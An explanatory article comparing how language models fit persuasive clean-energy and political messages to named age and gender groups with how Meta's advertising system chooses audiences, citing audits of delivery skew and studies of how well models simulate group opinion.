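# Demographic Targeting by Language Models and by Advertising Platforms

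## What it would mean for a model to reproduce a targeting strategy

Demographic targeting means fitting a message to a group, such as an age band or a gender, and choosing who receives it. Political campaigns, charities and companies have done this for decades, and social media companies sell it as a service. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can now write the message within seconds when a user names a cause and a group.

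GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, wrote one such appeal to persuade a woman over 65 to support clean energy. It begins "Dear [Name]" and invites her to "embrace a brighter future for our children and grandchildren". It then mentions cleaner air and better health, followed by a sustainable world that "we" can ensure together. The model's message to a man aged 18 to 24 begins "Clean energy protects your health and future". That message refers to *your* health and *your* community, and much of it consists of instructions, such as to embrace renewables and avoid respiratory issues.

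The two messages, both printed in *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026), can illustrate a difference but are too few to establish one. Islam picked them from opposite extremes of a score for forceful wording. Each prompt also gave the model a theme, so the mention of grandchildren may come as much from the researcher's instructions as from anything the model associates with older women. Another model in the same study, Mistral-Large-2.1, wrote a brisk appeal for a woman over 65 that starts "Save money and our planet!" and promises that her grandkids and her wallet will thank her.

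A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It writes by repeating that prediction, adding one piece at a time. The prompt is the text, usually an instruction, that the user gives it to continue. The simplest prompt in *Who Gets Which Message?* explains what "pro-energy" and "clean-energy" mean, then says: "Generate a message in 50 words encouraging [Age], [Gender] to adopt [Stance]". The researcher fills in the brackets. Naming a group in the prompt is called *demographic conditioning*. The model and the task stay the same from one request to the next, and only a few words in the prompt change.

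Conditioning can also go well beyond age and gender. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that inserted up to nine self-reported facts about a reader's demographics and politics into the prompt for GPT-4. The model then wrote for that one person, based only on this description.

### The three decisions in microtargeting

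*Microtargeting* means using data about small groups or individuals to choose messages, recipients or both. Writers on the subject differ in which they emphasize. *Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with LLMs* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2024) defines it as the precise tailoring of messages to demographic segments. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) focuses mostly on how precisely an advertiser can pick who will get an ad. Both papers describe parts of a process that involves three decisions.

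Targeting requires deciding how to divide the public, whether by age and gender, by region, or by something less obvious. Facebook offered advertisers more than 50,000 interests when Sapiezynski and colleagues studied it. Because most Facebook users with an interest in country music are white, an advertiser can use that interest as a proxy for race.

*Tailoring* is changing a message's content or style to suit a particular audience. For example, a campaign can give older voters a different argument for wind power, or make the same argument in a different tone.

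Someone also has to decide who sees each message, which is *delivery*. A campaign that mails printed letters decides this with its address list. On a social media platform, the advertiser only sets limits on who can see the ad. The budget is seldom large enough to reach everyone within those limits, so the platform chooses who sees it, favouring people it predicts will respond (delivery optimisation).

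A campaign can make any one of these decisions carefully and neglect the others. It can send the same leaflet to a finely chosen list of households, which is microtargeting without tailoring. It can also write separate posts for students and pensioners and publish both to the whole country. The European Union's 2024 regulation on political advertising already separates some parts of a targeting strategy. It names both "targeting techniques" and "ad-delivery techniques", and bars both from profiling people on sensitive data such as religious or political beliefs.

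A language model asked for text determines only what the message says. In Islam's experiment, the researcher divided the public into eight groups, two genders by four age bands, before any model generated text, and nobody received the messages. An advertising platform mainly determines who receives an ad. It also supplies many of the categories advertisers use to divide the public, but the advertiser usually supplies the text.

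The two therefore work from different evidence. A platform can show an ad, record who clicks and adjust, all without information about what older women like to read. A model answering a single prompt gets no such feedback and draws instead on a vast quantity of writing by, for and about older women, including a good deal of cliché. The model's nearest human counterpart is the campaign's copywriter, which complicates any comparison with "the targeting that platforms do". If mostly women saw an ad, the advertiser may have asked for women, or the platform may have predicted that women would respond to text written for a general audience.

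### From voter files to prompts

The practice is older than social media. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe how American strategists bought customer records from loyalty programmes, subscription lists, online shops and car dealers and combined them with voter records. The merged files showed which makes of car or kinds of alcohol each party's voters preferred, so strategists could use a person's purchases as a clue to their politics. George W. Bush's re-election campaign used such methods in 2004. Consultants of the period sorted voters into groups with names like "Older Suburban Newshounds". In 2008 Barack Obama's campaign added extensive surveys and used the resulting profiles to predict which conversation scripts would work on which voters, which helped it choose what to say as well as whom to contact.

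In 2012, online advertising still took less than 1.7% of political advertising budgets. But campaigns no longer needed to build their own databases, because Facebook had records of its users' activity on and off the site, did the inference itself and sold the result. By 2016, Donald Trump's campaign was running up to 175,000 variants of the same ad in a day, and Facebook provided employees to help campaigns use its tools.

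In all of these cases, people or platforms made the decisions, and researchers studied them accordingly. Islam writes that microtargeting is "typically studied as a human or platform-level phenomenon", and that little is known about how language models behave when given the task. Islam describes the 2026 paper as the first systematic analysis of that behaviour, but Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, had already asked ChatGPT for 1,700 slogans for a savings product, about a hundred for each of 17 target groups. For "any individual" it produced "Save Smarter, Achieve More!"; for a man, "Savings made easy, man-style!"; for a woman, a slogan that began "Savings made beautiful." Hackenburg and Margetts had earlier used GPT-4 to tailor messages, but they measured the effect on readers and paid less attention to the wording. Islam added a broad audit of the text itself, covering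 word choice, style and persuasive framing across age and gender.

### Three senses of "reproduce"

Islam writes that researchers know little about how models "internalize and reproduce demographic targeting strategies". "Reproduce" can mean at least three things here, and each requires different evidence.

The weakest sense of reproducing a targeting strategy is *differentiation*, in which the model's text changes when the named group changes. To show it, a researcher sends the model many pairs of prompts that are identical except for the group, and compares the results. Many pairs are needed because a model usually samples among likely next words, so the same prompt sent twice tends to give two different texts. The difference between groups has to stand out from that variation. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) used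 this design on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. One of its prompts requests a message asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, with "female" or "male" inserted before "coworker". Every model tested wrote differently for the two, so differentiation is well supported, at least for gender.

A stronger claim is *resemblance*, meaning that the model's changes match those that real campaigns make for the same groups. Testing this requires comparing the model's output with messages that campaigns wrote on the same issue for known audiences, to see whether the differences between groups run in the same direction. For example, if a model uses more family language in messages for women, the comparison would show whether campaigns do too, and by a similar amount. Islam's 2026 audit contains no such comparison. Its themes come from an earlier study of real climate campaigns, but the researcher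 assigned them, and every group received every theme equally often. The models therefore could not choose which argument to use for a group, which may be the larger part of what a campaign strategist does.

Suitable campaign texts are hard to find. Islam and Goldwasser worked with climate ads from Meta, Facebook's parent company, and counted an ad as aimed at women if only women had seen it. They warn that this may differ from what the advertiser intended, since an ad's audience depends on delivery as well as the campaign's choices. Their examples also show how hard it is to separate strategy from stereotype. An ad seen only by women asks for a pledge to cut carbon pollution for the sake of their children's future, while one seen only by men promotes propane for heating rural homes. Copywriters know the stereotypes too, so a model that mentions grandchildren in a message for an older woman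 could be both matching real campaigns and repeating a cliché. The informative cases are those in which campaigns depart from the cliché after looking at their data.

The third claim is about readers. *Targeting gain* is the extra persuasion that comes from matching messages to groups, compared with giving everyone the best single message. Let P(m, g) stand for the average change in attitude that message m causes in group g. For two groups of equal size, with message m₁ for group g₁ and message m₂ for group g₂,

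targeting gain = ½ [P(m₁, g₁) + P(m₂, g₂)] − the largest value, over all available messages m, of ½ [P(m, g₁) + P(m, g₂)].

If the same message works best on both groups, targeting cannot improve on sending that message to everyone, however well the writer knows the audience. Targeting helps only when groups respond differently to different messages, and Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research in which such differences are rare.

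Evidence for a gain has to come from an experiment in which people read randomly assigned messages and then report their views, or act on them. The result also depends on what the tailored messages are compared with. A researcher can test them against *false targeting*, in which people receive a message tailored to attributes they do not have, or against a *generic message*, which the model wrote without information about its audience. Beating false targeting is easier, because a message that plainly addresses somebody else may put readers off. In the donation appeals of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), falsely personalised messages did worse than the other kinds in both experiments, but correctly personalised ones raised more money than generic ones in only one. A single generic message is also just a stand-in for the best single message, which a researcher could find only by testing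 several.

### Passing one test and failing two

An invented case shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose a model writes two clean-energy appeals, an assertive one for young men and a warm one about grandchildren for older women. The wording differs reliably over hundreds of runs, so the model differentiates. Suppose next that campaigns in the same region, after years of testing, send older women figures on heating bills and send young men appeals about their families. The model's changes then run opposite to theirs, and there is no resemblance. Finally, an experiment measures how many points each appeal adds to support for clean energy:

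| | Young men | Older women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive appeal, written for young men | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Warm appeal, written for older women | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Giving each group its own appeal yields 4 points among the young men and 3 among the older women, an average of 3.5. Sending everyone the assertive appeal yields an average of 4.5, so the targeting gain is minus one point. Swapping the two groups' appeals would also have done better than targeting, averaging 4.

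In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, readers could tell slightly that GPT-4 had tailored its messages to them. Those who received a correctly tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say it would most persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. But across four political issues, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference small enough to be chance. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found a small but consistent advantage for ads that matched the reader's personality, so tailoring can help under some conditions. However, demographic labels such as "woman over 65" and "man aged 18 to 24" don't specify personality.

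A model can also fail one of these tests and still pass another. It could imitate a campaign's habits exactly and persuade no one, if the campaign's tailoring was useless. Or it could find an approach that works on older women but that no campaign has tried.

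## How campaigns and platforms decide who sees a message

Suppose a campaign wants to run its clean-energy appeal for women over 65 as an ad on Facebook or Instagram, both owned by Meta. The campaign submits the text and an image, a description of the audience, a budget, and an objective, such as getting as many clicks as possible. Each time one of the apps has space to show someone an ad, Meta's software finds ads whose audiences include that person, narrows them to a few thousand candidates, predicts how the person would respond to each, and runs an auction. The whole process takes less than a second.

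### Choosing an audience

The most familiar way to describe an audience is by attributes. Some, such as age and gender, come from what users enter in their profiles. Others are interests and behaviours that Facebook infers from users' activity. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports that Facebook offered advertisers more than 1,000 well-defined attributes and hundreds of thousands of looser ones.

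An advertiser that already has a list of people, such as a campaign with a voter file or donor list, can upload it instead. Facebook matches the names, email addresses or phone numbers with its own accounts, and the advertiser can then show ads to the matched people, a group Facebook calls a Custom Audience. The advertiser can also build a Custom Audience from visitors to its website, using tracking code.

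A Lookalike Audience starts from one of these lists. Facebook looks for qualities that the people on the list have in common and finds other users who share them. Facebook doesn't publish how it defines similarity, but Sapiezynski and colleagues cite earlier audits in which lookalike audiences resembled the people on the original list in demographics and political leanings. So a campaign that uploads a list of its donors to build a Lookalike Audience can get people of much the same race, age and politics without specifying any of these.

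Advertisers can combine these tools, for example to reach people on a list who are in a certain age group and have a certain interest. They can also use them to exclude people from an ad's audience.

### Proxies for traits that advertisers can't select

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from using age, gender or ZIP code to target ads for housing, jobs and credit. In January 2022 it removed, for all ads, targeting options that referred to political affiliation, religion, race, health or sexual orientation.

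Sapiezynski and colleagues examined what political advertisers did next. They collected the targeting records of all 22,479 accounts that ran political ads to Americans in the month before the November 2022 midterm elections. To find out which interests could stand in for party, they uploaded one list of registered Republicans and another of registered Democrats, then used Facebook's own audience-size estimates to see how many people on each list had a given interest. From the two shares they calculated a skew:

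skew = (share of Republicans − share of Democrats) ÷ (share of Republicans + share of Democrats)

The result runs from −1, if only Democrats have the interest, to 1, if only Republicans do. For example, 12.3% of the Republicans and 5.2% of the Democrats had an interest in the rock musician Ted Nugent, which gives a skew of 0.40. Advertisers spent millions of dollars on ads that included or excluded people by interests like this one:

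| Interest | Skew | Spending on ads that excluded it | Spending on ads that included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck Dynasty (reality show) | 0.44 | $1.6m | $0.7m |
| Ted Nugent | 0.40 | $3.0m | $0.1m |
| Kid Rock (musician) | 0.24 | $3.7m | $0.0m |
| NPR (public radio) | −0.13 | $0.7m | $2.3m |
| The Shade Room (celebrity news with a mostly Black audience) | −0.74 | $0.0m | $1.2m |

Both parties used people's interests as a proxy for their politics. Democratic-leaning accounts spent a median of $14,696 on each interest that skewed Democratic and $1,387 on each that skewed Republican. For Republican-leaning accounts, nearly half of the interests they used skewed Republican and served to include people rather than exclude them. None of the interests was a perfect proxy, and some spending went to people on the other side, perhaps to win them over or to discourage them from voting.

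A proxy can work even if it describes people incorrectly. Facebook listed many Black users as interested in *The Breakfast Club*, a 1985 film. Sapiezynski and colleagues suspect that Facebook's software had confused the film with a radio show of the same name. Because the mistake was consistent, advertisers could still use the interest to reach Black users.

These records show which audiences advertisers wanted to reach, but they are less useful for learning what advertisers wanted to tell each one. Facebook reports each advertiser's targeting by week, without linking it to individual ads. If an advertiser ran two ads in the same week and used both NPR and Duck Dynasty for targeting, an outsider can't tell whether it wrote a different message for each audience or sent both the same one.

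### How much control advertisers have in 2026

Meta now encourages advertisers to leave most of the choice of audience to its software. *Advantage+ audience*, a page of Meta's developer documentation updated in June 2026, describes the main setting for this. With the setting on, the software can look beyond the audience the advertiser described, within firm limits on location, minimum age, language, and excluded Custom Audiences. The minimum age can't be higher than 25, and the advertiser can't set a maximum. An advertiser can still enter a narrower range, such as 25 to 35, but it works only as a hint because the firm age limits return to their defaults. *A Guide to Meta Ads Targeting in 2026*, written for advertisers, similarly distinguishes "audience controls" from "audience suggestions".

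A campaign that wants to show an ad only to women over 65 has to turn the setting off, because while it is on, the campaign can't set the minimum age to 65 or strictly limit the audience by gender. Meta turns the setting on automatically for new ads when the advertiser leaves age, gender and interests at their defaults. An advertiser who narrows them usually has to specify whether the setting is on or off, or the system returns an error.

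Turning it off doesn't restore full control. According to *Advantage Targeting*, another page of Meta's documentation, the company automatically widens interest targeting and lookalike audiences for many objectives, including clicks and purchases, when this would bring more results at a lower cost. Age, gender, location and exclusions stay as the advertiser set them. For these objectives, Meta would probably now treat an interest in deer hunting, which Virginia's House Republicans used in 2022, more as a starting point than as a limit. Advertisers should still be able to exclude Ted Nugent's fans.

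### Retrieval

Even with these limits, too many ads remain to evaluate each one closely. In December 2024, Meta introduced a system called Andromeda for the first round of selection, called retrieval. It narrows tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, which larger models then evaluate. The number of ads is growing quickly, partly because advertisers now use AI tools to make them.

Andromeda saves time by arranging the ads in a hierarchical index, which is a set of groups within groups. As a simplified example, suppose 10 million ads are divided into 1,000 groups of 10,000. The system can score the 1,000 groups first, then score only the 50,000 ads in the five most promising groups. This takes 51,000 calculations instead of 10 million, and more layers can reduce the total further. However, the system can miss a good ad if it is in a group that the system never opens.

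Meta's engineers train the index together with the neural network that searches it, so the groups don't have to follow categories that a person would choose, such as "energy" or "cosmetics". They report that Andromeda improved recall, the share of suitable ads that the first cut keeps, by 6%. They also report an 8% improvement in ad quality on selected segments. Before Andromeda, this stage relied on many hand-written rules and could personalise ads only a little.

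Delivery also depends on retrieval, which the campaign can't observe. If the software leaves an ad out of the few thousand candidates it retrieves for a particular woman, she won't see the ad then, even if she fits the campaign's description exactly.

### The auction

The remaining ads compete for the space. Instagram tells its users that the winner is the ad with the highest "total value score", which depends on the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and the quality of the ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule as a formula:

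total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad or install an app. The quality score reflects feedback from people who have seen or hidden the ad, along with features such as sensational language. Advertisers usually give Meta a budget, and its software bids for them in each auction.

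Suppose an advertiser bids 100 cents per click for a clean-energy ad with no gender setting, and the ad's quality score is worth half a cent. Meta's models predict each person's chance of clicking, and these predictions average 3% for women and 2% for men. The strongest competing ad is equally likely to be worth any amount between 2 and 4 cents, whoever the viewer is.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
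| Bid × estimated click rate | 100 × 0.03 = 3 cents | 100 × 0.02 = 2 cents |
| Quality score | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Total value | 3.5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Auctions won | 75% | 25% |

If there is one auction for each of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the ad reaches 750 women and 250 men. Women see the ad three times as often as men, even though their predicted click rate is only one and a half times as high, because each auction has a single winner and a modest difference in value can decide a large share of auctions. If the strongest competing ad were always worth exactly 3 cents, the ad would reach every woman and no men.

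Competition can also have the opposite effect. Suppose other advertisers want women more, so that the best competing ad for a woman is worth between 3 and 5 cents. The clean-energy ad then wins only 25% of the auctions for women, the same as for men, and its audience is evenly split. The share of women in an ad's audience therefore depends on both Meta's predictions and how much other advertisers are willing to pay.

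Ali and colleagues found signs of this price effect on Facebook. They ran the same ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached with the smallest budgets and less than 45% with the largest. This is probably because women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them.

### Where the predictions come from

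Since 2025, Meta has trained a very large system called GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model) to improve these predictions. Accounts differ on what GEM does. Search Engine Land's *Inside Meta’s AI-driven advertising system*, an article for marketers, calls it the "central AI brain" of the ad platform. In this account, Andromeda selects which ads can be shown, and GEM supplies Andromeda with predictions and selects which ad should come next. The word "generative" might also suggest that GEM writes ads.

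Meta (2025) calls GEM a foundation model, a large general model that its engineers use to improve many others. They train it on the content of ads and on records of how people respond to ads and ordinary posts. They then transfer what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that make the predictions when someone opens an app. One method is knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a small model to match the predictions of a large one. Because the large model's predictions go out of date, an extra component corrects them using the latest observed responses.

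So GEM mostly affects which ad wins indirectly, by making other models more accurate, and some of those models may well work at the retrieval stage. In August, Meta (2026) said it optimises GEM to predict clicks and conversions, which are purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants. Meta doesn't describe GEM as a second system that evaluates ads after Andromeda, or as a tool for writing ads.

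The models that run live have also grown. In March, Meta (2026) described one that processes a person's long history of behaviour once, then reuses the result to score each candidate ad. Earlier models repeated much of this work for every ad, so using long histories took too much computation. Meta reports that the new model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, has raised conversions by 3% and the click rate by 5% among the users it covers.

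### Job and housing ads

Outsiders can't inspect these models, but they can buy ads and see who gets them. Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 doing this on Facebook. Their ads had different content but ran at the same time, with the same budget and audience settings. The ads therefore faced the same competitors, and any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook's software treated the content.

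The researchers first ran an ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics. Neither was targeted by gender, but over 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were men and over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad were women. The image mattered most. With a blank image, no text and only a link, the audience was 48% male for the bodybuilding ad and 40% male for the cosmetics ad. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but adding the pictures restored the large gap.

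The gap was there from the start, so it probably didn't come from the software looking for more men after men clicked on the bodybuilding picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences almost completely reversed within an hour, although how often men and women clicked didn't change significantly.

A further experiment more directly ruled out users' reactions as the cause. The researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square but a computer could still read the picture. Among American adults generally, the audience was 58% male for the invisible masculine pictures and 44% male for the invisible feminine ones, about the same as for the visible versions. Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically and using the result to choose an audience.

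The job ads covered eleven occupations. Each occupation's ad had five versions, each showing a different person or nobody. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber jobs was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's audience, so the researchers inferred it from location. They uploaded North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, and checked which regions each ad had appeared in.

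They used the same method for housing ads but ran each one twice, swapping the regions, in case people in one place wanted a different type of home. Ads for cheap houses for sale reached an audience that was about 51% Black, while ads for luxury rentals reached one that was over 72% Black. A comparison ad unrelated to housing also reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, so the ads for cheap houses departed most from the usual pattern. Few people would have guessed this from stereotypes about race and wealth, whereas the lumber and cashier results follow stereotypes closely.

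These results establish that an advertiser can request a broad audience and get a narrow one because of the ad's content. They come from ads the researchers ran in 2019, asking Facebook to seek clicks, so they don't show how job ads in general reach people or how large the differences are with Meta's current models.

### Political ads

The same group then tested whether this also happens with political messages, in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). They spent $13,700 showing ads to registered Democrats and Republicans in North Carolina. Most of the ads were copies of real ones from the campaigns of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, a candidate for the Democratic nomination. Democrats made up about 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad, 47% of those who saw a neutral ad about voting, and 39% of those who saw the Trump ad.

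The ads showed no significant difference when they were targeted at lists of people who had donated to the campaigns. This is surprising, since donors should be the easiest people to match with a party. Ali and colleagues speculate that Facebook had too little information about the donors. The pattern returned when the researchers used Facebook's own labels for liberal and conservative users, although it was weaker in larger audiences.

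Supporters might have reacted better to their own candidate's ad. To rule this out, the researchers made three copies of an ad with an American flag and a call to register to vote. When an advertiser submits an ad, Facebook automatically fetches the page it links to, and the researchers set up their server to recognise these visits. The server gave Facebook a Trump campaign page for one copy, a Sanders campaign page for another, and a neutral page for the third. People who clicked on any of the copies went to the same government site about registering.

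The three ads looked identical to everyone who saw them, yet Facebook delivered them along party lines. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much with the ad that seemed to Facebook to link to Sanders as with the one that seemed to link to Trump. Among liberals, the Trump version cost 1.2 times as much as the Sanders version. The ads were set to reach as many people as possible, so the difference doesn't depend on asking Facebook for clicks.

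The researchers also tried to reach everyone in an audience by running ads for seven days and limiting how often one person could see them. In a conservative audience, the Trump ad reached 21,792 people and the Sanders ad reached 17,964. Reaching users with opposing politics also became more expensive as the users who were easier to reach ran out. Showing the Sanders ad to the first thousand liberals cost about $5, and showing it to the first thousand conservatives cost about $10. After it had reached 10,000 people in each group, the next thousand cost about $15 for liberals and $37 for conservatives.

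A campaign can therefore reach its opponents' supporters, but it has to pay more to do so, and one with a small budget may mostly reach people who already agree with it. Small budgets are common. Ali and colleagues cite an analysis in which 82% of the political ads in Facebook's archive had cost less than $100.

### Attempts to correct the skew

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. It later extended the change to job and credit ads. The resulting Variance Reduction System compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who could have seen it. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but 60% of the showings have gone to women, the variance is 0.1, because a tenth of the showings would have to move to men to match the eligible audience. The system then raises or lowers the bid in later auctions to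 bring the makeup of the two groups closer together.

Imana and colleagues tested Meta's correction by running the same ads with and without it. The correction reduced the variance, but the corrected ads reached fewer people for the same money. Splitting the budget, by paying separately to reach each group, increased exposure in every group and cost less than Meta's method.

Meta's correction doesn't extend to ordinary political ads, and advertisers can't enable it for them. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that it also doesn't help groups outside its categories, such as Spanish speakers. A campaign that wants its clean-energy ad to reach men and women equally would have to split its budget between the two.

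### Learning from behaviour

All these predictions come from recorded behaviour. Meta's engineers train GEM on sequences of up to thousands of events per person, including clicks, views and purchases, together with facts such as age and location. The model receives each ad as a numerical representation of its text, image and format. The models learn which combinations of people and ads have led to a response before, and their predictions for a new ad improve as more people respond to it.

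An accurate prediction is enough to win auctions, even without an explanation of why an ad works. The clearest example is the transparent pictures, which Facebook's software sent to different audiences even though they could not have affected anyone.

Optimising an ad for clicks may not be enough to persuade people. Facebook records whether somebody clicked on an ad for wind power, but it usually doesn't measure what that person thought about wind power before and after seeing it. Someone who already supports clean energy may be more likely to click than someone who is undecided, in which case optimising for clicks would show the ad less often to the people whose minds it could change. Comparing the click rates of two appeals doesn't solve this, because the platform may have shown them to different mixes of people. If 900 older women click on an ad about their grandchildren's future, the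 campaign still doesn't know whether they responded to the grandchildren, the photograph or the promise of lower bills, or how many of them already had solar panels.

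## How a language model fits a message to a named group

A language model asked to write the clean-energy appeal normally works only from the prompt, which includes the words "woman, over 65", and from what it learned in training to write after words like those.

### Sampling from a conditional distribution

A model assigns a probability to every possible text, which one can write as p(text | group, stance, context). The bar means "given". The stance is the position the message should promote, and the context is everything else in the prompt, such as a word limit or an assigned theme. Because the model writes one piece at a time, the probability of a whole message is a product:

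p(text | group, stance, context) = p(w₁ | group, stance, context) × p(w₂ | w₁, group, stance, context) × …

Here w₁ is the first word, w₂ the second, and so on. The group appears in every factor, so naming a different group can change any word. Suppose the message so far reads "Clean energy means a better future for your". The model might give "grandchildren" a probability of 30% if the prompt specifies an older woman and 1% if it specifies a young man. If the model picks "grandchildren", that word becomes part of the text it continues and can change the rest of the message, for example by making "legacy" likelier two sentences later.

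Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, shows what kind of text this favours. With stance and context fixed,

p(text | group) ÷ p(text) = p(group | text) ÷ p(group)

When a prompt names a group, some texts become more likely than they are on average over all groups. By Bayes' rule, the factor by which a text becomes more likely equals the group's share of the messages containing that text divided by its share of all messages. Suppose that 10% of the clean-energy appeals in the training data address older women, but 60% of those that mention grandchildren do. A model that has learned these frequencies will mention grandchildren six times as often for older women as it does on average.

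This formula doesn't include persuasion. A campaign wants the message with the largest P(m, g), the attitude change that message m causes in group g. A message can be very typical of a group without changing anyone's mind. Typical messages will persuade only to the extent that the people who wrote the training text already knew what worked.

### Where the dependence on the group comes from

Much of the training text that mentions older women is about them, including news stories, novels, jokes and health advice, often written by people who are neither old nor female. Older women wrote some of it themselves, such as posts about their own heating bills. Advertising copy is closer to the task of writing a message for them, because it addresses them and is meant to sell them something. The training text also includes marketing guides on what to emphasise for which customers.

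These sources can conflict. Older women discussing heat pumps may write mostly about noise and unreliable installers, while advertisements aimed at them show smiling families. But a message that mentions grandchildren could reflect any of the four sources, so readers can't tell from the output which one influenced it.

Developers then train the model further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Someone comparing two appeals for a woman over 65 can judge whether each looks suitable for her but can't observe whether either would persuade her, so the training probably rewards recognisable tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that preference training also pushes a model towards the most common view in a group, so that many different kinds of Democrat become one typical Democrat. They suggest this may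 be why GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its generic ones, since real members may find a message written for the typical member stereotyped. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes a similar loss of variety after this kind of training and calls it "consensus collapse".

### Three meanings of "internalise"

Islam asks how models "internalize" targeting strategies, which could mean learning a statistical association, storing a rule of marketing practice, or predicting how the group would respond.

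An association only requires that some words become more likely when the prompt names a group, and differences in the output are enough to show it. Such an association is enough to explain the savings slogan "Savings made easy, man-style!" To study the association inside the model, a researcher would look for a pattern of activity that appears when the prompt names the group, then alter the pattern and check whether the text changes.

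A stored rule would be more general, such as "stress security to older buyers and novelty to younger ones". A model with such a rule should apply it to a product that didn't exist when its training ended, and should follow professional practice where that differs from the stereotype. If marketing guides advise against mentioning age to older customers, for example, the model should leave grandchildren out of its appeal. Asking the model to state its rule is weak evidence, because a model can recite advice it doesn't use, and language models are unreliable at explaining their own output. Finding an internal component that is active for many products would be better evidence, if removing it stopped the tailoring but left the model able to answer factual questions about the group.

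If a language model predicted how the group would respond, it could compare the likely effects of different messages before choosing one. It should then be able to identify which of two appeals persuades older women more, even when the answer is surprising. Its writing should also change when the prompt adds evidence about how the group reacts. If the prompt reports that older women disliked appeals about family, the model should stop mentioning grandchildren, even without an instruction to leave them out. The model should also have an internal representation of the predicted reaction, and changing that representation should change which message it writes.

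### How accurately models simulate group opinion

Predicting how a group will respond to a message is easier with an accurate picture of what the group already thinks. Researchers have studied how well models capture groups' views extensively because they hope to use models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey participants, and it could reproduce some groups' views, such as which presidential candidate they preferred. In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with American survey data. None accurately represented the opinions of 22 demographic groups, and telling a model to answer as a member of the group helped only modestly. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) reports that adults aged 65 or older were among the groups that the models' default answers represented worst,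 and that Santurkar's team didn't test whether naming an age group would help.

Newer models still have serious problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude models and two Llama models on questions from an American survey and a survey of values in 63 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent's demographics and asked how that person would answer. The paper compared the models with a simple lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with similar demographics.

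On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right between 17% and 25% of the time when they had to give a single answer. No method can do very well at this, because people with the same demographics often disagree, and *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that the model cannot tell them apart.

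A campaign writing for a group needs to know how groups differ, though it may not need to predict individuals. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured these differences with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It ranges from 0, when group membership doesn't help predict an answer, to 1, when it fully determines the answer. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% among people and 60% to 69% in the models.

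Other researchers describe the same models as *flattening* groups, which may seem to be the opposite problem. An invented example shows how the two go together. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question:

| | Group A says yes | Group B says yes | Overall | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.01 |
| Simulated people | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0.49 |

The simulated groups differ more from each other because the people within each group differ less. The overall figure is exactly right, so a researcher who checked only the total would find nothing wrong. The Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reported the same pattern in September, finding that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between subgroups and make some answers look nearly universal.

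The exaggeration would matter to anyone who asked a model which group to target. Chen, Zhu and Zheng checked whether their most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the most extreme simulated answers to the group that was most extreme in reality. It picked the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. On whether the government should provide for everyone, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points in reality and by 74 in the simulation. The smaller Claude model exaggerated less than Sonnet, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a safer guide. The study covers neither the strongest models of late 2026 nor models trained on survey data. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which reviews earlier work, notes that such training brings simulated answers closer to real ones.

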